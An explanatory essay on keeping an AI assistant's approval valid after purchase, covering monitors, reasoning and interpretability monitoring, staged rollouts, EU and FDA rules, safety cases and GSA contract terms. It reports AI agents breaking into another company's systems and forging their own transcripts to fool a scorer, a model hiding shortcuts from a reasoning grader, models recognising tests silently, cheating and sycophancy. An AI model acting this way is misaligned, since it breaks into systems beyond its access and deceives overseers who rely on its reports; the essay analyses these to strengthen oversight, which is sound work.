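An automated monitor is a program, often another language model, that examines far more outputs than people could. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic uses to find people misusing Claude. After each reply, the system gives the model a short instruction to assess the conversation. The assessment covers whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether the model refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation, with a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

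On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Since June it has also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

For the benefits office, even a 1% false-positive rate would produce about 4,600 false alarms a week. Suppose a monitor for the office's own limits performed equally well, and 1 in 10,000 answers violated those limits. The monitor would flag about 36 of the 46 violations each week, and more than 99% of its alarms would be false. If the reviewers spent their 400 weekly checks on randomly chosen flagged answers, they would still find about three violations a week. That is nearly 80 times as many as they would find by checking a random sample of all answers, which would turn up about one violation every 25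 weeks.

That estimate is generous, because the 78% measures agreement with another classifier, which makes its own mistakes, and because recognising a request for malware differs from recognising a wrong deadline. A model that assesses its own conversation is also missing the same information it lacked when it answered, so it would probably approve an outdated deadline it had just given. To catch such errors, the monitor needs the current rulebook or a different model. The office should also review some answers at random, since reviewers who read only flagged answers will never learn what the monitor misses.

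### Monitoring what a model writes to itself

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors check it for signs of trouble. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI as believing that its present monitor, which was not running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This supports monitoring, but it is the developer's own estimate of how its product would have performed.

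The same incident is a reason for caution. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had researched how to forge, edit or delete their own transcripts because they expected a scorer to read them. Henry reports that about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful forgeries, all on a small scale. METR could not rule out that it had missed better ones.

Training can weaken this kind of monitor without any deliberate forgery. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe how Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning for shortcuts, which are ways of getting a high score without doing the task as intended. When a grader can see the reasoning, a model can avoid the penalty by not taking shortcuts or by not mentioning them.

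Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the training run, while words associated with shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model went on mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the grader's penalty caused the model to mention them less.

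Suppose the model takes 100 shortcuts at the start, and treat the 26% as a rise in their number. At first it mentions about 89 of them. By the end it takes 126 and mentions about 80. Someone monitoring the model by counting only the shortcuts it admitted would report an improvement of about 10%, when the behaviour had become about a quarter more common. The run was small and not part of any production model, so these rates don't describe the Gemini that customers use. But they mean a buyer who relies on written reasoning should ask whether the supplier's training has penalised what the model writes there.

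Even without such a penalty, written reasoning may become less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explained that Anthropic was increasingly concerned about models doing more of their thinking without putting it into words. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

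Anthropic's response is to monitor the model's internal activity directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one way to translate that activity into text. One copy of the model turns a list of internal numbers into a written description. A second copy tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone, and training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers match the originals. A description that leaves out important information makes the match worse.

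During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, this method revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but did not mention this in its output. The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity, but Lindsey states that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, and a buyer has no grounds to trust them more than their developer does.

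How much concealment matters depends on the failure. If the assistant gives a wrong deadline, a reviewer with the rulebook can spot the error without knowing how the model reasoned. Hidden reasoning is more dangerous when the visible output looks fine but the assistant has done harm elsewhere, such as by saving a note to memory or changing a record through a tool. The benefits office could rely less on inferring the model's reasoning if it logged memory writes and record changes in a separate system that the assistant can't edit.

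### Harm that has already happened

Monitoring a live system detects a failure only after it has happened, and this is true for developers as well. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) described better containment and monitoring that the company had introduced in the month after it disclosed its models' intrusions into real computer systems. The lessons may protect other organisations in future, but they came too late for those already affected.

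Supporters of monitoring can reply that the office controls how many people a new fault reaches. In a **staged rollout**, the office first sends a small share of queries to a new version. If that share is 1%, the version answers about 4,600 queries a week. Reviewers can still read 400 of those answers, and detection depends almost entirely on how many they read. They would still catch a rise in bad answers from 1% to 3% in about 1.3 weeks, but the version would have given about 180 bad answers by then, compared with 18,000 in a full release.

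A staged rollout helps much less with rare failures. A version that fails once in 10,000 queries would fail about twice in a month at this stage, and reviewers might see neither case. If so, the office would record no failures and extend the version to everyone. A staged rollout also requires the supplier to offer both versions at once, and it doesn't help with failures that arise without a new version, such as those caused by a change in the law.

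The office can also limit the damage by using the assistant in ways that allow mistakes to be corrected. It can let the assistant explain an appeal deadline in the chat but hold any formal letter for a day, so that staff can correct errors before it is sent. It can also keep a secure record of who received which answer. If reviewers discover in June that the assistant has been giving a wrong deadline since April, staff can then contact everyone who received it. Neither measure can undo a breach of privacy, so the office also needs a filter that blocks messages containing private information before they are sent.

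Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a similar distinction for the company's own use of its models. It assesses reversible threats separately from irreversible ones, and monitoring after the event separately from measures that block an action. The benefits office could use the same division to decide which mistakes it can tolerate and learn from, such as giving a wrong opening time, and which it cannot, such as missing an emergency.

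### Cost and false reassurance

Reviewing 400 answers a week takes just under seven hours at a minute per answer. Over the three-year contract, that is about 1,040 hours, compared with 50 hours to mark a 3,000-question test before purchase. The reviewers would still have read fewer than one answer in 1,000. For an assistant that explains opening hours, the office might do more good by spending the money on another caseworker.

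Some of the burden falls on the supplier. Rao and colleagues cite other researchers' warning that, to keep their models' reasoning readable, developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax" by deploying slightly weaker models or spending more to run them. A supplier competing with cheaper rivals has a reason to avoid that tax, and its customers might not notice.

Monitoring can also make an office more confident than the evidence justifies. After 25 weeks without a violation, the reviewers have read 10,000 clean answers. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%, or 600 failures a month. Workshop participants also worried about the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easiest to get. Response times are easy to measure, so a monthly report may include many of them and little about hungry claimants.

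These are reasons to **test the monitor itself**. Each week, the office could mix 20 invented violations, unmarked, into the reviewers' 400 answers, then exclude them from the count. If the reviewers catch only 15 of the 20, they are probably missing about a quarter of the real violations too. At a true rate of 3%, they would then find an average of 9 a week instead of 12, and an alarm set at 10 would take about 2.4 weeks to go off, on average, instead of 1.3. The office can then lower the threshold or train the reviewers.

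The same approach works for automated monitors, although invented failures may be easier to spot than real ones, especially where a model is trying to avoid detection. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that independent evaluators work inside AI developers and test specific claims about the developers' monitors. The evaluators would check, for example, whether monitors run wherever the developer uses its agents internally, whether a monitor would detect an agent operating without permission, and whether the monitor itself can be trusted. This last check matters because developers often build monitors from their own models.

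The proposal concerns developers' internal systems, and the first pilot, with OpenAI, is recent. A benefits office could ask the same questions about a monitor it buys. A supplier might report that its monitor catches 95% of planted violations, but if the monitor covers only English conversations, the figure does not apply to claimants who write in another language.

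## When a changed system needs fresh approval

If monitoring shows in June that the benefits office's assistant no longer behaves as it did in September, the office has to decide whether its September approval still covers the assistant. A conditional approval makes this easier because it lasts only while stated conditions hold, for example that the supplier keeps the same model version and that no more than 1% of answers break the office's limits. The office need not approve the assistant again while the conditions hold, as on the one-time view, but somebody has to keep checking them, as on the continuing view.

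Aviation regulators have long combined approval before use with monitoring afterward. In the United States, a manufacturer receives a type certificate once the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has accepted an aircraft's design. Each aircraft of that type also needs an airworthiness certificate, which remains valid only while the owner maintains the aircraft as the rules require. Manufacturers must report certain failures within 24 hours of confirming them. If other aircraft of the same design are likely to have the same fault, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect or repair them. Operators may not fly an affected aircraft that does not comply.

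The comparison with aircraft has limits. An engineer can measure a crack in a wing against a known safe length, but nobody has an equivalent measure for alignment. An airline would also notice if the manufacturer replaced an engine, but a supplier can replace a hosted model overnight and the buyer might not notice.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies a similar scheme to high-risk systems, which include those that public authorities use to judge whether people qualify for essential benefits. An assistant that only explains the rules is probably outside this category. If the office were in an EU country and wanted a version that also estimated whether each claimant qualifies, the Act would call the supplier the system's provider and the office its deployer.

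Before selling this version, the supplier must complete a **conformity assessment**, which shows that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. For a benefits system, the supplier carries out the assessment without an outside inspector. The supplier's record of the assessment is important because the assessment is the legal baseline for measuring later changes to the system.

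A **substantial modification** requires a new assessment, even if the office is the system's only user. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, defines this as a change that the supplier did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the supplier assessed the system. *Recital 128* in the European Commission's online copy of the Act gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance.

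CERRE applies the definition of a substantial modification to a retailer that buys a system for ranking outside applicants for entry-level jobs. The personnel department starts using it to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. CERRE considers this likely to meet the definition. It finds other changes harder to classify, such as retraining the system on the past year's applications or lowering the shortlist's cut-off through the supplier's own settings page. It also finds it harder to classify a supplier's replacement of the underlying model with a newer version, the change a benefits office has most reason to expect. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on such cases.

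The definition also has a gap for a buyer concerned with alignment, because it refers to the Act's requirements and not to the office's intentions. An update that made the assistant flatter claimants could break the office's limits without clearly affecting any legal requirement. The office therefore needs its own conditions, regardless of the update's legal status.

Under the Act, a change to a system that continues to learn after sale is not a substantial modification if the supplier specified it in the initial assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation. CERRE points out that suppliers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define that assessment. Even a broad definition is unlikely to cover installing any future model, because the supplier could hardly have assessed a model that did not yet exist.

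After sale, the supplier must follow a post-market monitoring plan to collect and analyse evidence of how the system performs throughout its life. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), an amendment in force since July 2026, kept this duty. However, the Commission no longer has to issue a binding template for the plan and must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Suppliers can fit their plans to their products more easily, but buyers may find the plans harder to compare.

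The office must also monitor how the system operates, based on the supplier's instructions, and pass relevant information back to the supplier. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the supplier and the authorities and suspend use. If the instructions are vague, the office will have little idea of what to watch for.

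**Serious incidents** include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The supplier must normally report an incident within 15 days of learning of it, but within 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Under the Omnibus, a supplier that built both the model and the system generally reports to the EU's AI Office, which passes the information to a national authority.

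Most of this is not yet in force for the benefits office. The Omnibus moved the start of the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the monitoring and incident-reporting duties. But these duties apply only to high-risk systems, and the articles that define that category start later, so the duties probably have little practical effect before then.

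Systems already on the market when the rules take effect are covered only if their design later changes significantly. However, suppliers and buyers of systems intended for public authorities must take the steps needed to comply by 2 August 2030, even without such a change.

A buyer can also become a provider. If an assistant was sold only to explain the rules and the office used it to judge eligibility, the office would take on the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment. The Omnibus lists what the original supplier must then give the office, where relevant: technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The supplier does not have this duty if it clearly stated that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one.

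### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more detailed method for foreseeable changes. A manufacturer can submit a **predetermined change control plan** with its device, and the FDA reviews both together. The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan has three parts: the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact.

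A manufacturer of software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans might say in the first part of the plan that it will retrain the model to read images from two more makes of scanner. In the second, it might promise to test the new version on 2,000 scans not used in training, and to release it only if it finds at least 90% of strokes with no more false alarms than before. The third part would cover the risk that the new version becomes worse at reading images from the original scanners, and how the test would reveal this.

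Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release the retrained version without a new marketing application, as Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* explains. If the new version finds only 87% of strokes, the plan does not cover its release. The manufacturer also has to apply again if it wants the software to look for tumours.

The benefits office could use this method when the law changes. Its approval could let the supplier update the rulebook that the assistant searches, provided the assistant then passes a test of 200 questions on deadlines and 300 on privacy. The method suits a new model less well. Nobody can describe in advance how a model that hasn't been trained yet will differ from the old one, so the approval would rest almost entirely on the test.

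Even a well-planned update to one AI system can cause problems in others that rely on it. CERRE describes a hospital with four AI systems from different suppliers. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Two others use that estimate, one to advise on anaesthetic doses and the other to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first supplier then updates its model as planned and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. A "high risk" score now refers to a somewhat different group, so the alarm system may perform worse although nobody has changed it. No supplier has made a substantial modification, and only the hospital can easily see all the systems together.

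Approval in advance also depends on somebody monitoring the device in use, and there is little evidence that this happens. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined approval documents for 692 devices and found that only 9% described a prospective study for surveillance after sale. Some manufacturers may monitor their devices without saying so in these documents, but a hospital could not tell from reading them.

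In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic and colleagues (2025) found 943 reports of malfunction or harm for 823 AI devices. Nearly all the reports concerned a few products. The other devices may have worked well, or their users may not have recognised or reported failures.

Recalls give a somewhat better picture of the faults that people found. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) counted 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. This suggests that many of the faults were present at approval, which is a reason to test more before sale as well as to watch more closely afterwards.

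### How small changes add up

Suppose the office's approval lets the supplier release an update without review if the update raises the violation rate by no more than 15%. The supplier releases ten updates, and each raises the rate by 10%. None needs a review, but together they multiply the rate by 1.1^10, or about 2.6.

| Updates so far | Violation rate | Violations a month | Rise since the last version | Rise since the accepted version |
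|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 20,000 | – | – |
| 1 | 1.10% | 22,000 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1.21% | 24,200 | 10% | 21% |
| 5 | 1.61% | 32,200 | 10% | 61% |
| 10 | 2.59% | 51,900 | 10% | 159% |

This resembles the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but removing thousands does. The office's problem is easier because it can choose what to compare each version with. If it applies the same 15% allowance to the total rise since the accepted version, the second update triggers a review.

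Comparing each new version with the accepted version also takes far less testing than comparing it with the previous one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the violation rate from 1% to 1.1%, at the usual 5% significance level, the office would have to mark about 163,000 answers from each version. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2.6% would take only about 1,100 from each. With its usual 3,000 questions, the office would expect 30 violations from one version and 33 from the next, and chance alone often moves such a count by five or six. It would therefore probably miss each of the ten steps but easily detect their combined effect.

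The office still has to decide which version becomes the baseline after a review. If it is the newly approved version, the supplier can continue as before, with a review after every second update. After ten updates and five reviews, the rate would again be 2.6 times as high. The office could have refused at each review, but the rise might have looked small enough to tolerate every time. A fixed ceiling, such as 1.5%, prevents this because it does not move when the office approves a new version.

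Comparing an update with the last version is still useful because it can catch a decline that the baseline and the ceiling miss. Suppose one update cuts violations from 1% to 0.4%, and the next raises them to 0.8%. The assistant is still better than the one the office accepted, so neither the baseline nor the ceiling triggers a review. But violations have doubled since the last version, and the office would want to know why.

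The puzzle also assumes that every update makes the assistant worse. If five updates each raise the violation rate by 10% and five each lower it by 10%, the rate ends about 5% below where it began. Steady deterioration is more likely when the supplier faces constant pressure in one direction, such as pressure to cut the cost of each answer.

Existing rules vary in how far they address accumulated changes. When the FAA decides whether a design change is significant, it must consider all relevant earlier changes too. This has not stopped long chains of changes. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 as an amendment to a type certificate from 1967. Faulty activation of a new flight-control feature then contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

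The EU's definition refers to what the supplier foresaw in the initial assessment, which suggests a comparison with the baseline, but it includes no method for adding up several changes. CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider periodic reassessments of whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification, and adds that regulators should weigh the burden this would create. The interval would also matter, because if updates came monthly and each added 10%, the rate would have more than tripled before the first annual reassessment. A trigger based on the total change would prompt a review sooner, but the office or the supplier would have to keep measuring.

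### Safety cases and what ends them

A **safety case** shows which conditions an approval depends on, which a test score does not. It is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use under stated conditions. The main claim rests on smaller claims, each supported by evidence, so readers can also see which events would undermine the argument.

| Claim about the benefits assistant | Evidence | What should end reliance on the claim |
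|---|---|---|
| It almost never reveals personal data | 3,000 privacy tests of the accepted version | A new model, or a new tool that can read case records |
| It breaks the office's limits in about 1% of answers | Weekly review of 400 answers | An alarm from the running total of violations |
| Reviewers notice most violations | Invented violations mixed into their work | Reviewers catch fewer than 15 in 20 |
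| It gives correct appeal deadlines | A check against the current rulebook | A change in the law |
| Claimants with no money for food reach a caseworker | Trial transfers during staffed hours | A cut in staff or opening hours |

When one claim fails, the office does not have to redo everything. A new appeals law, for example, does not invalidate the privacy tests. The EU's general guide to product rules takes the same approach. According to CERRE, a manufacturer that makes a substantial modification need not repeat tests on aspects it does not affect. With a language model, it is hard to know what is unaffected, because training on one subject can change behaviour on another. After retraining, it is safer to assume that all the evidence about the model's behaviour is out of date.

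Evidence can also become weaker while the system stays the same. If researchers discover in March that the office's model often recognises when it is being tested, the privacy result from September is weaker than it seemed, and the office should reconsider it. Having the approval expire after a set period, such as 12 months, gives some protection against changes that nobody thought to list.

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Cârlan and colleagues, 2024) proposes partly automating this upkeep. Developers would link each claim to measured indicators, so that they learn when the measurements no longer support it. The method works best for claims that somebody can measure often, so it would help little with rare breaches of privacy.

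OpenAI has begun to apply the idea to its own models. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). OpenAI aspires to documentation that amounts to a safety case, but it doubts that safety cases for AI can easily become as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each new level of capability.

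OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the approval of a trained model into three stages: research, use by the company's own staff, and release to outsiders. A model needs a review before it moves to the next stage, and the conditions for approval still matter between reviews.

An approval can lapse automatically, without a meeting. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI trains its frontier models without an internet connection, and a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. Staff can also stop a research job themselves, which ends the model's output within 35 seconds. The automatic stop works because an internet connection is easy to define and fairly easy to detect. The office could likewise make an approval lapse when the model version changes,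 but it could not do this for a slight rise in flattery.

OpenAI also has a written framework for managing severe risks from its models. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the framework needs updating if a model's capabilities change materially or new integrations raise the risk, with a formal review at least every 12 months. These are sensible triggers for a buyer to copy, but the buyer still needs its own because OpenAI's reviews concern its models in general and cannot cover the benefits office's rulebook, claimants or staffing.

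A safety case can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, even though it had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that the people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and had left many of the identified hazards unresolved. An office whose AI assistant has caused no complaints for two years could easily make the same assumption. It can reduce this danger by having someone outside the project look for evidence against each claim in the safety case.

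### When re-approval delays a repair

Strict conditions can keep a dangerous version in use. Suppose the assistant reveals another claimant's details in one answer in 10,000. The supplier has a fix ready, but the office needs six weeks to approve any change. In that time the assistant would reveal claimants' details about 280 more times. Suppliers may also make fewer improvements if each one requires a new round of tests. CERRE warns against reading "substantial modification" so broadly that it discourages improvements, and recommends excluding routine changes from the definition. Its corporate members would benefit from that advice, but the concern is reasonable.

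The EU's transitional rule creates a similar incentive. A supplier with a system on the market before December 2027 can avoid the high-risk requirements for a time by leaving the design alone. If the best repair for a fault is a significant redesign, making it would subject the system to the whole Act, so the supplier might choose a smaller and worse repair.

Many repairs need no fresh approval. The office can switch off the faulty feature at once or return to an accepted version without the fault. Approval in advance can cover other repairs, such as adding blocked phrases to the privacy filter. Fresh approval also doesn't have to take six weeks. The office's 3,000-question test takes about 50 hours to mark, so ten people could finish marking it in a day.

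Exempting all urgent repairs from checks would be a mistake, because they can cause damage themselves. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, meant to help its software recognise new attacks, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company had sent the update to customers everywhere at once. With a staged release, it would probably have found the fault after far fewer machines had crashed.

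A better arrangement is a temporary approval. The supplier names the fault, makes the smallest change that repairs it, and runs a short test on the affected behaviour and on the limits that protect claimants from the worst harm. The office can then use the repaired version for, say, 14 days. If that version has not passed the full test by then, the approval lapses, and the office returns to an accepted version or passes the affected queries to staff. Without a short deadline, suppliers would have a reason to describe ordinary updates as urgent repairs.

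## Contract terms that fix a promise and terms that continue

The benefits office can decide that an update needs fresh approval, but the supplier has to wait for that approval only if the contract requires it. The office's rights depend on the legal form of each promise as well as its subject, so two contracts could both contain the sentence "the assistant protects claimants' personal data" and give the office different rights in month 14.

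### Five legal forms

A **representation** is a statement of fact that one party makes to persuade the other to sign. The supplier might represent that its assistant answered 300 privacy questions in August without revealing anyone's details. If that is false, the office can usually claim compensation, and in serious cases it can undo the contract. The supplier has still kept its word if the statement is true but the assistant reveals someone's details in October.

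A **warranty** is a promise that something is or will be true. Under the US Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted for sales of goods, a breach of warranty normally occurs at delivery, even if the buyer finds the defect much later, unless the warranty explicitly extends to future performance. Courts may not apply the code to a hosted assistant, which is mostly a service, but the contract's wording about timing still matters. A supplier could argue that "the assistant protects personal data" describes only the day of delivery, but could hardly argue this about "the assistant will protect personal data until 31 August 2029".

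A **continuing duty** requires the supplier to achieve a result, or only to make an effort, throughout the contract. If the supplier must keep the rate of wrong deadlines below 1%, a rate of 2% is a breach. If it must only use reasonable efforts to keep the rate below 1%, a supplier that tested sensibly and still reached 2% may have met its duty.

A **right** lets the office act without proving that anyone broke a promise, and a **remedy** is what the office gets when somebody did.

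| Legal form | Example | View of alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | The assistant passed 300 of 300 privacy questions in August | One-time |
| Warranty for a period | No more than 1% of answers will break the office's limits before September 2029 | Continuing for behaviour, with no new evidence |
| Continuing duty | The supplier will test the assistant every month and send the results | Continuing for evidence |
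| Right to test or suspend | The office may test the live assistant, or switch it off, at any time | Continuing, but the office does the work |
| Remedy | The monthly fee falls by 10% while a breach lasts | Depends on the promise it enforces |

### The GSA clause and its drafts

The US General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts through which many federal agencies buy goods and services. In March 2026 it published the first draft of clause 552.239-7001, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026). Suppliers objected, and GSA issued a revised draft in June. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) compare the two drafts in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*.

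GSA released the final text in late September. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that contracting officers could use it immediately, before its effective date of 19 October. It is a class deviation, a departure from GSA's own regulation that lasts until the agency withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking with another round of public comment. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, an agent or a similar product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It would cover a federal version of the benefits assistant.

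| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful answers | Commercial efforts | Supplier must ensure them | Reasonable efforts |
| What triggers seven-day notice | Any change to the AI service with a material effect | Any change with a material effect | A material change with a material effect |
| Suspension | Until the supplier resolves the problem | Until the supplier resolves the problem | At any time |
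| Liability for the cost of removing the system | No cap | A cap that the contracting officer fills in | At most 25% of the affected order |
| Models from other companies | The contractor answers for their compliance | Due diligence, with separate terms for each role in the supply chain | Best efforts in vetting; terms pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data |

Between June and September, GSA weakened the promises about how the model behaves and strengthened the government's power to stop using it. The seven-day notice term requires a supplier to report a weakened guardrail but does not forbid weakening it. A contractor that removes a privacy filter on Monday and reports it by the following Monday has met that term. The government can then suspend the system, but it can claim a breach only if another term required the filter to stay. The terms on change therefore mostly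 give the government continuing evidence and powers, with little lasting promise about alignment unless the agency adds one.

### Early access to the next model

Under the final clause, a contractor must use reasonable efforts to give the government access to a successor model before discontinuing or replacing the current one (Zava, 2026, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*). Both models must be available together for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor one. The March draft had the same periods.

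Thirty days is enough for a useful comparison. If the benefits office asked both versions its 3,000 questions, marking the answers would take about 100 hours, so three people could finish within a week. Like the test before purchase, the comparison could easily miss rare breaches of privacy.

Dividing versions into major and minor is a weak point, because suppliers choose their own version numbers. In Gray Swan's tests, Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. An update that increased cheating by that much would deserve the full 30 days, whatever the supplier called it. The update that made GPT-4o sycophantic had no new name, so a supplier could argue that it was not a successor model and that the office had no right to try it first.

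Many contractors also resell a model that another company controls. When that company retires the model, the final clause requires the contractor only to pass on the news within five business days and to make best efforts to provide the successor once it is available. Zava cites a recent case in which Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice, telling them on 30 September 2026 that one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November. A contractor that used its full five business days would have left the government 54 days. A 30-day evaluation of the successor would leave 24, which is too few to find another supplier if the successor fails.

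Testing tools can also disappear. OpenAI had scheduled its Evals dashboard, a service for testing models, to shut down on that same 30 November. An office that kept its test questions only there would have had to rebuild its tests during the period meant for running them.

### Notice when a system changes

Both drafts required 30 days' written notice of certain planned changes. The June draft covered adding, replacing or materially changing a model, or any company that develops, operates or integrates it. That wording would cover switching models, but perhaps not rewriting the assistant's instructions, which doesn't change the model. A buyer that wants advance notice should require it in its own contract and list the instructions, tools and filters as well as the model.

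The final clause gives the contractor seven calendar days after identifying a harmful change to describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any negative effects found. Will quotes the clause as covering any "material change that materially increases" output bias, decreases safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or degrades the performance or truthfulness of outputs.

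The text now requires both the change and its effect to be "material", whereas the June draft covered "any change" with a bad enough effect. A contractor could argue that a one-word edit to the instructions is too small to be a material change, even if it ruins the answers about appeals. The government could reply that a change is material whenever its effect is. That is the more sensible reading, but it makes the added word redundant, and courts usually prefer readings that give every word a meaning.

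The parties could also disagree about how large an effect must be to count as material. Suppose an update raises the assistant's violation rate from 1% to 1.1%. The supplier could accurately describe this as a rise of a tenth of a percentage point, and the office as 2,000 more bad answers a month.

The two sides may even disagree about whether a guardrail has weakened. Suppose a new version answers more questions from people asking about the claim of an elderly parent they look after. The supplier sees fewer needless refusals, but the office sees disclosures to people who have no authority to receive them. The supplier judges first, because the seven days start only when it identifies a harmful change. The office can reach a different view through its own tests if it knows to check for these disclosures.

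This starting point also rewards suppliers for not testing. A supplier that tests its system every week will identify more harmful changes, and have to give more notices, than one that never tests. But a contractor using another company's model will often not know about a change unless that company publishes release notes, as the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement pointed out in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). The coalition, which represents companies that sell to the federal government, asked GSA to require notice only of changes that the contractor knew about or could reasonably discover from the developer's disclosures.

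That would be fair to an honest contractor, but it would make the notice no better than the developer's release notes. A duty to test every month would do more, because the contractor would have to look for unannounced changes. The contractor, like the office, can test a model's behaviour without seeing inside it.

A seven-day notice, if it arrives, helps the office most when the change is small, because the office would be slow to find such a change by itself. Using the running total described earlier, its reviewers would need about seven weeks on average to detect a rise in violations from 1% to 1.5%. If the supplier identified the rise on day 10 and reported it on day 17, the office would learn of it about 32 days sooner and avoid around 10,500 extra bad answers. Reviewers would usually detect a jump to 3% themselves in about a week and a half, before the notice came.

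A seven-day reporting deadline is too long for sudden faults. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update about two days after recognising the problem, so a supplier with seven days to report could have waited until about five days after the withdrawal. Notice that late wouldn't protect claimants from bad advice, though it would still help an office find those who had received it.

### Tests, suspension and the cap on liability

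The final clause lets the government run its own automated tests on the system as deployed and configured for its users. The March draft required the contractor to supply the tools for these tests, but the final clause requires only best efforts to do so. Zava suggests trying the test route during a pilot, because a demonstration on a separate connection would not show how the live service behaves.

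The government does not have to announce its tests, and under the March draft it never had to reveal its questions or methods. The June draft, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), required it to disclose enough for the contractor to understand a finding of bias and correct the problem. This is fairer and makes repair more likely. The benefits office could show the supplier every failed conversation and still keep half its questions in reserve, so that the supplier can't tune the assistant to them.

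For systems that act through tools, the final clause also requires a summary of recorded intermediate steps, such as which sources the system retrieved and which model handled a request. The text describes this summary as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". That limit is sensible because a model's written account can differ greatly from what it did. A buyer can still use the record to check whether the assistant opened a claimant's file.

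The power to suspend a system "at any time" is the strongest continuing term in the clause. Both drafts tied suspension to unresolved performance problems, so a contractor might have argued that there was no problem or that it had already been fixed. Under the final wording, the government doesn't have to win that argument before protecting the public. The power is less useful if the agency depends on the system and has no replacement.

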